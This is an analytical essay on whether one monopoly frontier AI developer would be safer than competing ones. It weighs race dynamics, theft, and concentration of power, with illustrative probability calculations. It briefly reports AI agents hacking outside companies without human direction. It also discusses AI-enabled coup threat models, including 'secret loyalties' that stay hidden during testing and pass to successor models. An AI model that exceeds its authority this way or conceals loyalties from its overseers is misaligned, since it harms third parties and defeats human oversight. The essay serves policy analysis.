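# Whether a single monopoly AI developer would be safer than competing developers

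## What a single developer would mean, and safer against what

A small number of organizations, which writers on AI policy call frontier developers, train the most capable AI models of their time. These writers disagree about whether the world would be safer with only one such developer. A developer without rivals can stop to fix a problem without being overtaken, but nobody outside it is well placed to notice the problem. Competing laboratories have the computers, specialists and commercial motive to look for faults in each other's systems, and few other organizations have all three.

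Both halves of the question rest on the idea of a race, a contest in which each developer gains by being first and so has a reason to spend less time on safety. A race uses up slack, the time and money a developer can spend on safety without losing its position to a rival. Much of that slack would go to alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the present situation as a race among developers who wish, or claim to wish, to slow down and spend more on safety, but who cannot because the others would pass them. The words "or claim to wish" matter because removing the rivals gives a developer slack whether or not its wish was sincere.

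### Four arrangements

A single developer, or monopolist, is the only organization able or allowed to train frontier models within a stated territory. Three quite different kinds of organization fit that definition, and people often confuse them with a fourth arrangement that is not a monopoly.

A private monopolist is a company whose competitors have merged with it, given up or fallen too far behind to catch up. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on centralizing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do), considers how this could happen without a government order. Training might become so expensive that only one company can pay for it. The authors doubt that cost alone would create a monopoly, because if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, a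 second company can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. The authors worry more about a leader whose AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves so fast that no one can catch up, though they think outside oversight and forced sales of slightly older models could prevent this.

In a national state project, one government owns or directs the only frontier developer in its country. Public ownership of the whole industry, which Ackerman (2026) calls for in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, would not necessarily produce a single developer, because a state could own several companies and let them compete. Smaller government stakes would also leave every rival in place. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, notes reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5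 percent of its equity, and that India may take a small share of the developer Sarvam AI. Such stakes create a conflict of interest, because the same government becomes shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority. Kalash proposes a passive public fund, separate from the ministries that regulate and buy AI. A full state monopoly would make this conflict worse and leave no private competitor to turn to.

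A multinational project with exclusive rights belongs to several governments, which forbid frontier training anywhere else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the plainest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI, working in one highly secure facility, while member states banned everyone else's large training runs. The consortium would start with models no more capable than existing ones, try to prove them safe, and stop building if it could not. Hausenloy and his colleagues concede that putting all safety research in one place could slow it down, and they allow for a somewhat less secure alternative, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories.

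Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a smaller membership. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that the chip supply chain depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and so could settle most matters alone, but releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or changing its fundamental aims would require a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The proposal follows the example of Intelsat, the satellite communications organization of the 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*,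 the US government backed a global satellite system partly to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. The choice at that time was between two kinds of single provider, and the same can happen with AI.

In the remaining arrangement, rival developers agree to common limits, which vary in severity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition of states restrict research that contributes to frontier AI for as long as the danger remains catastrophic, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Proposals for pacing are lighter and would slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Under either kind of limit, each developer keeps its own staff and knowledge of how such systems fail.

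In practice, the line between a single developer and competing developers is less clear. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* treats a unified global project as one possible exit from a treaty, so an agreement among rivals could end in a monopoly. Forethought's 2024 note suggests that several developers might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. That body would then decide what anyone may build, much as a monopolist's board would. Competition would survive mainly as separate organizations whose experts can judge one another's work, which is the part of competition that matters for some of the safety arguments.

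### One country or the whole world

A monopoly within one country ends the race among that country's developers. It doesn't directly affect developers elsewhere, and it could either ease or intensify the race with them. Forethought considers the case of a single Western project facing China. Merging all the Western projects and their computing power could speed up the leader and still reduce racing, because a country with a large lead has less reason to hurry. It would reach the dangerous stage earlier and have more room to pause there. But China might centralize in response, and the merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive than the companies it replaced. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it would also find it politically harder to stop when stopping mattered. Forethought tentatively guesses that racing with China would probably intensify.

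So a national monopolist can slow down only as much as its lead over the nearest foreign developer allows. Forethought accepts this limit in its international plan, which calls for "at least a short-term monopoly", in law or just in practice. It argues that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

A worldwide monopolist would escape the limit, but someone would have to stop everybody else. Hausenloy and colleagues would do this by restricting computing power, since large training runs need many specialized chips, which are hard to hide. Cloud providers in member states would block any run above 10^24 floating-point operations (the individual calculations a computer performs), and export controls would keep chips from countries that refused to join. They say they do not address whether such a ban is politically feasible, and they acknowledge that a fixed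 threshold would become less effective as better algorithms get more capability from the same computing power, so it would have to be lowered repeatedly.

Their threshold already looks low. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly twenty times the threshold, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 took 3.4 × 10^24. American and Chinese developers have therefore both passed the limit that the consortium was supposed to enforce. A ban on new training also would not recall models that have already been released. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, and in data from early 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of these trailed the best closed models by only four months on average. If a training monopoly had been created then, many people would already have had near-frontier models.

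### Three dangers

"Safer" needs an object. The dangers that people have in mind when they argue about a single developer fall into three groups.

Loss of control and accidents cover cases where an AI system does serious harm that its developer did not intend. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked outside companies without a human directing them, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

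Misuse or theft covers harm that people do with a model, whether they have ordinary access to it or have stolen it. For example, a gang might use a chatbot to write fraudulent messages, or a foreign government might steal the weights and run the model without its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that this sort of fraud is well documented, although systematic data on how common it is are scarce. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

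Concentration of power means that a small group gains control over others and no one can effectively check it. For example, the head of the only frontier developer could secretly have its system trained to obey him, and the army and civil service could then adopt it because there is no other supplier. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty, and thinks it would be easier to install unnoticed in a single project because fewer independent people would have the skill to expose it. Bengio and colleagues instead divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and their chapters on systemic risks cover jobs and human autonomy. A reader using only these categories could easily conclude that a monopoly poses no particular risk.

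Eliminating rivals would reduce some of these dangers and increase others. A single developer would have less reason to hurry, which should lower the risk of losing control if it uses the extra time well. But it would have no competitors to expose abuses, offer customers an alternative and keep any one group from holding the best systems alone. The effect on theft could go either way. A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would also be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough it would have more buildings and employees for spies to exploit. Forethought tentatively believes that centralization would protect model weights more reliably against weaker thieves than against China.

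Suppose, for illustration, that competing developers carry a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control and a 2 percent chance of a lasting dictatorship, and that a monopoly would halve the chance of catastrophe and triple the chance of dictatorship. If the two outcomes are equally bad and do not overlap, a monopoly lowers the total risk from 12 percent to 11 percent and is slightly safer. If the chance of catastrophe under competition is 4 percent instead, a monopoly raises the total from 6 percent to 8 percent. Two people could therefore agree on how a monopoly would change each risk and still disagree about whether to have one, because they began with different estimates of how dangerous the technology is. They could also disagree about how bad a dictatorship is compared with a catastrophe.

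Similar reasoning lies behind Forethought's view that centralization is probably bad on balance because of the power it concentrates. The authors call this view very uncertain, have not modeled the trade-off, and put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues put it. They also expect the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement to be larger than the difference between one developer and several. That seems right, so comparing a carefully designed monopoly with an unregulated race, or a corrupt monopoly with well-regulated rivals, tells us very little about whether one developer is safer than several.

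Whether a single developer would be safer depends on the alternative as much as on the danger. In Forethought's 2026 comparison, an international project would concentrate power more than regulated private companies would, but less than a project run by the United States alone. An international project could therefore reduce or increase the danger of concentrated power, depending on what it replaced.

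### The market as it stands

No AI developer has a monopoly today. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. Gul adds that dozens of companies in China produce competitive models.

The lead among US developers has changed more than once. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the record holder from late 2024, Google DeepMind from the end of March 2025, and OpenAI again about two weeks later. In Epoch's scores for the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the four-point gap between first and third is about three to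 four months of progress. The margins of error overlap enough that even the order is uncertain.

Chinese developers are further back. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, by Epoch AI's reckoning, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Estimates from late 2026 are close to that average:

- 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and adds that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power.
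- ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months by date of public release, but suspects that the true gap is about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may reach nine months.

El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, takes the contrary view. It reports that China is closing the gap quickly and that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, nearly matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. The magazine asked seven models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most built one that worked fully, at prices from about $4 to $49, so the trial is better evidence about cost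 than about who has the most capable models.

If these estimates are roughly right, an American monopolist formed now would no longer face the competitors that are weeks or a few months behind it, but would still face those that are six to nine months behind. It would have only a little time to slow down, unless Chinese developers slowed down as well. ChinaTalk suggests they might to some extent, estimating that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models.

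There is no monopolist to observe, so the evidence has to be indirect. Formal models of races can isolate the effect of adding or removing a competitor, but they have to assume how developers behave. The conduct of existing rivals, including the pauses some of them made in 2026, shows how much safety work competition allows, but not what the same companies would do alone. Evidence about monopoly has to come from other dangerous technologies where a state held one, above all nuclear weapons, and has to allow for the differences between a reactor or a bomb factory and an AI laboratory.

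## The case for a single developer

Most people who want a single developer start with the argument from slack, which holds that a developer with no close rival can stop to study a fault in its newest model without losing much. If a developer with close rivals stops, it may hand the lead to one that does not know or care about the fault. Proponents also argue that fewer organizations would be making dangerous decisions, and that one organization is easier to guard and inspect than several.

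### Time to stop

Scott Alexander gives a short version of the argument in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). He writes that a single team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace and would not have to release an AI until it was confident the AI would work.

Delay costs a secure monopolist little because it can still earn the income later. For example, at an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a six-month delay reduces the present value of the monopolist's future profits by about 5 percent. A company with a rival six months behind could permanently lose half its customers during the same delay. The monopolist would still have to pay salaries and loans while it waited, and the public would wait longer for any benefits from the model.

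Forethought thinks slack would be most valuable after human-level AI arrives and before superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In remarks that Alexander quotes, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis imagines using a pause at about that point to have researchers analyze the systems in minute detail and perhaps prove their limits mathematically, with help from mathematicians such as Terence Tao.

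Developers with rivals have a reason to go at full speed now and slow down only when AI is close to being dangerous. Scott Alexander reconstructs this reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), though he warns that he is guessing at what OpenAI thinks. A careful developer with a two-year lead can use that lead to slow down only once. Slowing down now would give researchers two more years to study chatbots that use bad language, while waiting would give them two more years to study systems that might invent weapons.

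Alexander distrusts the plan to build a lead now and slow down later, because past leads did not last. OpenAI caught up with DeepMind, and within months of OpenAI's own advance, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models. The attempts to build a lead only brought the dangerous stage closer for everyone. A secure monopolist would not need this plan, because it could slow down both now and later. It might still face some racing, since teams inside one project can compete with each other. Formal models of races are needed to judge whether it would use its extra time for safety at all.

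### Fewer chances of a disaster

Each additional developer also adds another chance for something to go wrong. If five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 percent. A single developer would have to be almost five times as dangerous as each of the five to pose a greater risk than all of them together.

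Competing developers can fail for many of the same reasons. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever produced the right answers. If that method has a hidden flaw that makes models dangerous, every developer that uses it may produce dangerous models.

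Suppose that half of each developer's 2 percent risk comes from a flaw that would affect all five at once. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 5.9 percent, and a lone developer would be worse if it were more than about three times as dangerous as each of the five. If nine-tenths of the risk is common, the total falls to 2.8 percent, and the lone developer would be worse if it were more than about 1.4 times as dangerous. If all of the risk is common, the number of developers does not change the total.

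The reduction in risk also depends on which developer remains. If four developers each carry a 1 percent risk and a reckless fifth carries 6 percent, the average is still 2 percent and the total risk is 9.7 percent. Closing all but one developer cuts the total to 1 percent if a careful one remains, but only to 6 percent if the reckless one does.

The calculation should count dangerous attempts rather than developers. A monopolist that trained five risky models, each with a 2 percent chance of failure, would have the same 9.6 percent chance of at least one failure as five developers training one each. The argument therefore works only if a monopolist would make fewer attempts, or learn enough from each one to make the next safer. It also assumes that one failure is enough for a catastrophe. People who expect the well-behaved AI systems of four developers to contain the fifth's bad one will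 reject that assumption, while those who think it is much easier to kill or blackmail people than to protect them will accept it.

Disagreement adds to the danger even when every developer means well. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse": when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each developer, judging independently, has a 16 percent chance of concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake rises from 16 percent with a single developer to 58 percent with five.

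Developers can also reduce this risk without merging. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone, for example by deferring to the group's judgment. If the five developers in the illustration agreed to release the model only when at least three favored it, the chance of the mistake would fall to about 3 percent, compared with 16 percent for a lone developer. The curse is thus a better argument for joint decisions than for a single decision-maker, unless the monopolist seeks several independent opinions and acts on them.

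### Who has wanted one developer

Alexander suggests, though he calls it speculation, that DeepMind's founders wanted to gather all the AI talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could then take their time double-checking their work. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, supports this. It says Hassabis hoped to put the best AI developers on one team, an idea people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project.

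Elon Musk tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and failed. In Mallaby's account, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman later attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and used what they learned about its plans to help start a competitor, OpenAI. By April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Hassabis was describing DeepMind as one actor alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories, and was calling for more international coordination. His original plan required everyone capable of building advanced AI to trust the same people to build it. But people who want one careful developer often think it should be them, and Musk did not trust Hassabis.

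OpenAI then put a conditional version of the same idea in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise would allow competition for most of the race and remove one competitor near the end, when slack is most valuable. Alexander welcomed it but asked who would judge the odds, define AGI, and decide which rivals were safety-conscious. A company that doesn't want to stop competing can answer all of these questions in its own favor.

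Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. The charter containing that promise was still on the company's website in June, so OpenAI may not have formally withdrawn it. But its chief executive now seems to prefer a different approach. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes that it would be much better for people to hold power in a decentralized way than for a few companies to control superintelligence. He does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but this is closer to an agreement among rivals than to a merger.

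Jeffrey Heninger wants to merge competitors but keep them separate from their suppliers. In AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, he imagines an AI industry of five companies. One makes the chips, one writes the operating systems, one collects training data, one trains the basic models, and one adapts those models for particular uses. Any of the five could slow the others down if it became frightened, because none has a competitor the others could switch to. Heninger doubts that any single company could stop progress completely, but the most worried company would strongly influence the pace, the opposite of the unilateralist's curse.

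Heninger notes that antitrust law usually takes the reverse view and is more tolerant of companies that buy their suppliers than of companies that buy their competitors. He thinks this makes sense when faster progress is plainly good, but not when the technology might destroy humanity. The industry has not followed his advice on suppliers either. Altman says OpenAI is integrating vertically to lower its costs, and Google trains its models on chips it designs.

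Vipra and Korinek (2023) examine the argument in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a study of competition policy. They write that if competition pushes developers so fast that society has no time to put safeguards in place, then "monopolization through a responsible AGI developer is preferable to breakneck competition." This conclusion applies only to a responsible developer. They observe that some market leaders have promised to put safety first, but that the profit motive works against such promises.

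Vipra and Korinek also suggest that concentration could increase the danger. A dominant company earns larger profits and can put pressure on chip suppliers and skilled staff, so it may use these advantages to build powerful models sooner than several smaller companies would. They recommend that governments keep the market open to newcomers and regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities.

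Goldstein and Salib defend a moderate amount of market power because they think it promotes innovation. They read the work of the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt as showing that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to make an effort but not so much that they cannot profit from success. With roughly four companies at the frontier and others close behind, today's AI market may be near that point. Goldstein and Salib sympathize with concerns about human extinction but set them aside as separate from market power. If they are right about innovation, their argument offers little support to anyone who wants developers to have slack, because the market power they recommend would make AI advance faster.

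Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a monopoly would form by itself. Training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap, so followers keep catching up. In a 2023 paper, Vipra and Korinek expected training costs to push the market for the best models toward monopoly. Goldstein and Salib have the better evidence on this point, because the Chinese company DeepSeek has since shown how cheaply a follower can come close to the best models. If followers can catch up so easily, a single developer would need a law to keep them out.

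Safety is one reason to want the government to control who develops AGI. Alexander considers regulation that would let only three large technology companies work on AGI and make them do it slowly. As someone "sort-of-libertarian," he dislikes the idea, but he would accept it if nothing else worked. Altman has gone further. Futurism quoted him in early 2026 as saying that it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project," although he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. He gives no reasons in the quotation, so it is weak evidence that he accepts the safety argument.

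Ackerman called for nationalization in October 2026 for several reasons. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction and cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that it kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also objects to a few very rich men controlling people's jobs and freedom, and to what he sees as an investment bubble that threatens the economy. A private monopolist that moved slowly might satisfy someone who shared only his fear of extinction, but it would not satisfy Ackerman, because he also objects to the owners.

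Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis make the fullest safety case for a single developer in their proposal for an exclusive multinational consortium. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) reaches a related proposal through a different argument. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the first project to build it might become powerful enough to be, in effect, a world government. There could then be a single developer even if nobody had planned one, and the practical question would be which developer it would be.

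An author at Forethought thinks this possibility favors a project led by a coalition of democratic governments, under a temporary agreement that its members would renegotiate later. A company's AI might by default obey the company's chief executive. If a company got there first, its government would probably take over anyway, hastily and without consulting other countries. The author holds these views weakly and does not claim they outweigh everything else.

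### The rivals abroad

The main objection to the argument from slack is that a national monopoly still has foreign rivals. Alexander calls China the biggest problem for any American plan to slow AI down. Using illustrative dates, he asks whether readers would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. A country that stops its own developers may only delay superintelligence and change who builds it.

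Forethought suggests that a merger could give the United States more time to pause. For example, if American developers were 24 months away from a dangerous level of capability and Chinese developers were 31 months away, the Americans could reach that level and then pause for seven months before Chinese developers caught up. If merging their projects and computers got the Americans there four months sooner, they could pause for 11 months.

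The Chinese would still arrive in month 31, however, so the merger would not add any time before then. It would replace four months of work on weaker systems with four months of work on dangerous ones, which helps only if safety research on the dangerous systems is worth more. Forethought believes it is. But Alexander reported in 2023 that the alignment researchers he had talked to already had enough work to do on existing systems, and would most like to understand those before the next generation came out.

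A merger might also save much less than four months. Goldstein and Salib point out that capability follows a power law in computing power, so each further improvement takes a much larger increase in computing power. Pooling the chips of three or four companies would therefore advance capability less than the size of the pool suggests. Bureaucracy could use up some of the gain. Forethought also thinks China might try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

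China could also speed up. If it responded to the American merger with its own and gained six months, it would reach the dangerous level in month 25, five months after the Americans. The lead would then be shorter than if neither country had merged its developers, and both would have reached that level sooner. Forethought thinks China might even centralize more quickly and efficiently.

This pessimistic outcome may not happen. Forethought concedes that China may not have enough computing power to compete, or that the American merger could go surprisingly well. The large American advantage in computing power somewhat supports the first possibility. An American monopolist could also lengthen its lead by releasing less, since ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese developers would trail by about twice as long if they could not learn from American models. Without domestic competitors, it would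 have less commercial reason to sell its best models. If it withheld them, everyone else would have to do without them too.

Supporters of a national monopoly would also have to agree on the purpose of the lead. Some want it so that the United States can stop without falling behind, while others want the United States to reach AGI before China does, whatever that takes. Both groups could support the same merger and then disagree as soon as the project found a fault serious enough to justify a pause.

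### A harder target and a richer prize

The argument from slack depends on security, because a thief who copied a monopolist's model weights would end its lead at once. Security is also a separate argument for a single developer. Vipra and Korinek mention the view among AI safety researchers that a small number of developers is easier to monitor, and a small number also seems easier to guard. A thief who wants any frontier model can choose the developer with the weakest defenses, and merging the developers would remove that choice.

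Suppose a thief has a 20 percent chance of success against each of three separate developers, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 49 percent. A merged project with better security might reduce that chance to 30 percent. But the thief could put all his effort into one target, which would hold the most valuable model in the country. If the extra effort raised his chance above 49 percent, the merger would have made theft more likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

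According to Forethought, a single project would probably work closely with the US government and so have access to the highest levels of government security. But it might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks, leaving it less time to prepare its defenses. The government could also give several companies the same protection, or require them to buy it. Companies that expect to earn huge sums from AI would have good reason to comply. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several projects, but it says it lacks security expertise and lists this among the ways its judgment against centralization could be wrong.

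Forethought expects a merger to protect less against theft by China than against theft by criminals or poorer states, because China has far more resources and a national monopoly built to outrun it would give it a stronger motive to steal. Yet China is the only country whose theft would take away the monopolist's room to slow down.

A multinational project would include some countries that might otherwise steal from it, but the countries left outside would have more to fear. *AGI and World Government* warns that if they believed the project might become a world government, they might steal its weights, cut corners on safety in a project of their own, or attack it with military force. The paper proposes offering them large benefits from AGI and credible reassurance that the project would respect their sovereignty, but expresses reluctance to give authoritarian governments much formal power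 over it. The reassurance would be hard to make credible, because the outsiders could not enforce it once the project had succeeded.

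## The case for several developers

People who favor several developers worry mainly about concentration of power. They think that if there were only one project, citizens of its home country would be no better able than foreign governments to hold it to its promises. They also argue that because nobody yet knows how to align very capable AI, no single organization should choose the method for everyone.

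Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, gives this danger more weight in his own work than the report does. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists it as one of three new kinds of catastrophic risk, alongside loss of control to rogue AIs and chaos caused by weak actors.

### How one project would gather power

In a 2024 Forethought note on centralization, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that a merger would give one project all the chips, money and staff that several projects now divide. It would also remove the outsiders best able to catch the project doing something wrong. An engineer at a rival company understands how someone could tamper with a model, and her employer gains if a competitor's misconduct becomes public. After a merger, she would work for the project she might have exposed. Customers would also lose protection,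 because a developer with rivals has a reason to guarantee that its AI serves its users rather than its owners when suspicious customers can go elsewhere.

A monopolist would also have less reason to make its technology widely available. For example, a service might cost $10 a month per customer to provide, and the most that each of 100 million people would pay for it might be spread evenly from $0 to $100 a month. Competition would push the price toward $10, and at that price 90 million people would buy the service. A monopolist would make the most profit by charging $55, and only 45 million people would buy it.

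The monopolist could also refuse to sell its best system, since no competitor would take its customers. Hadshar and Davidson have in mind future AI that would let people shape their lives in ways nobody can today, so they expect people without it to lose a great deal of power.

Companies with rivals also sometimes hold back their best models. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a company gains less by waiting when rivals can soon release similar models. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that publicly available models are only a few months behind the frontier, and Epoch AI gives a similar estimate.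 A monopolist would have no rivals to close that gap, so it could keep its best models from the public for as long as it liked.

Hadshar and Davidson's third concern is that a single project would become close to the government. The president has limited time and can work much more closely with one project than with five. The project would gain resources outside AI, such as the government's legal powers and secret intelligence. The government and the project would also become less able to restrain each other, because officials who relied on the project's systems for their daily work would be reluctant to punish it, and its managers would be reluctant to refuse the officials who funded them.

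Concentrated power might also make accidents more likely. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that dictators can act quickly but tend to trust their own judgment too much, while democratic decisions take several views into account. He compares this to two ways of training an AI system, one that settles on the most likely explanation of the data and one that weighs every plausible one. He adds that authoritarian rulers focus on keeping power rather than foreseeing harm. If he is right, a monopolist whose chief answers to nobody would make poor use of its freedom from competition. But the comparison is only an analogy, and the safety records of real state monopolies are a better test.

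### Seizing a country with AI

A person who wants to seize power in a country normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and fails if too many refuse. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their 2025 report on *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might have refused. The AI would obey whoever controlled it unless someone had trained it to do otherwise.

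Exclusive access to superhuman AI systems is one way someone could carry out a coup. The head of the only project with such systems could use them for hacking, weapons design, propaganda and strategy, while everyone who might resist had nothing comparable. If there were competing developers, a legislature, a court or an opposition party could get similar help from another company, so the plotters' advantage would last only as long as their technical lead.

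A secret loyalty could work even if everybody had access to the model, because the model would behave normally in tests and daily use until it had an opportunity to act on the loyalty. Developers increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, so a disloyal model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. The army and the ministries might adopt several generations before anyone noticed. A government that bought from several companies would at least not depend entirely on the disloyal model.

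Suppose an army buys its AI from three suppliers, and each supplier's system has a 5 percent chance of carrying a secret loyalty. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one system is disloyal is 14 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single supplier. But the chance that all of the army's AI is disloyal falls from 5 percent to about 1 in 8,000, and even then the three systems would probably be loyal to different people. Using three suppliers is therefore safer if the loyal systems could defeat a disloyal one, but more dangerous if a single disloyal system could win by striking first.

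Competing developers protect less well against a head of government than against a company's chief executive. A president with enough legal power could order all three suppliers to install the same loyalty in their AI systems. Separate ownership alone would not stop him, though more people would know about the order, and any of them could refuse or leak it.

### A counterweight to DeepMind

OpenAI was founded partly out of fear that a single party would control AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a May 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." Google had owned DeepMind since 2014.

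Musk has since given a similar account of his motives. Fortune (2023) reports that he recalled working hard to recruit the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who might otherwise have stayed at Google, and that he imagined OpenAI as an open-source nonprofit that would balance Google's power. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." These emails are good evidence of what Musk feared but not of what Demis Hassabis intended, because Musk was a competitor who had failed to buy DeepMind.

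The founders soon had the same worry about each other. In the fall of 2017 they were planning a for-profit company to pay for more computing power, and OpenAI (2024) says Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the position of chief executive. On September 20 (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*), Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (*OpenAI Email Archives*). They said they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

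Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI. But they wrote that he had shown during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment. Musk replied that this was the final straw. He resigned as co-chair the following February and started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023.

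OpenAI published many of these messages while Musk was suing it, and it had a strong incentive to choose ones that made him look bad. Still, the founders wrote them before the lawsuit, and both sides describe the danger from DeepMind in similar terms. The episode also reveals a gap in the argument for several developers, because adding a second developer does little to prevent a dictatorship if one man controls it completely. OpenAI's founders therefore had to argue about internal checks as well.

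A competitor also has to be about as strong as the leading developer to counterbalance it. In early 2016 Musk wanted OpenAI's staff to feel "a high sense of urgency," and in July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. OpenAI therefore made a DeepMind monopoly less likely by racing against DeepMind. The same month, Brockman sketched a path for OpenAI from nonprofit to for-profit company to "Government project," with question marks in place of a date for the last step. He did not say whether the government would allow any other projects.

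### Several attempts at alignment

If nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, trying several may be better. Suppose each approach has a 30 percent chance of success. Five independent attempts would have an 83 percent chance of producing at least one that works, compared with 30 percent for a monopolist that committed to one approach.

Supporters of competition doubt that a monopolist would keep five teams working on five approaches for long, even though it could pay for them. In his R Street Institute article, Adam Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery in which companies try different ideas and find out which work. He argues that under nationalization, officials would decide which technical solutions to develop. A research director who believes in one method will tend to give it the money and computers, and skeptics inside a monopoly have nowhere else to apply for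 them.

Trying several approaches helps only if people can tell which one has worked and other developers adopt it in time. A developer that chose a bad approach might deploy a dangerous model before it learned that a competitor had found a better one. Today's leading developers have also used similar training methods, so their attempts are not fully independent.

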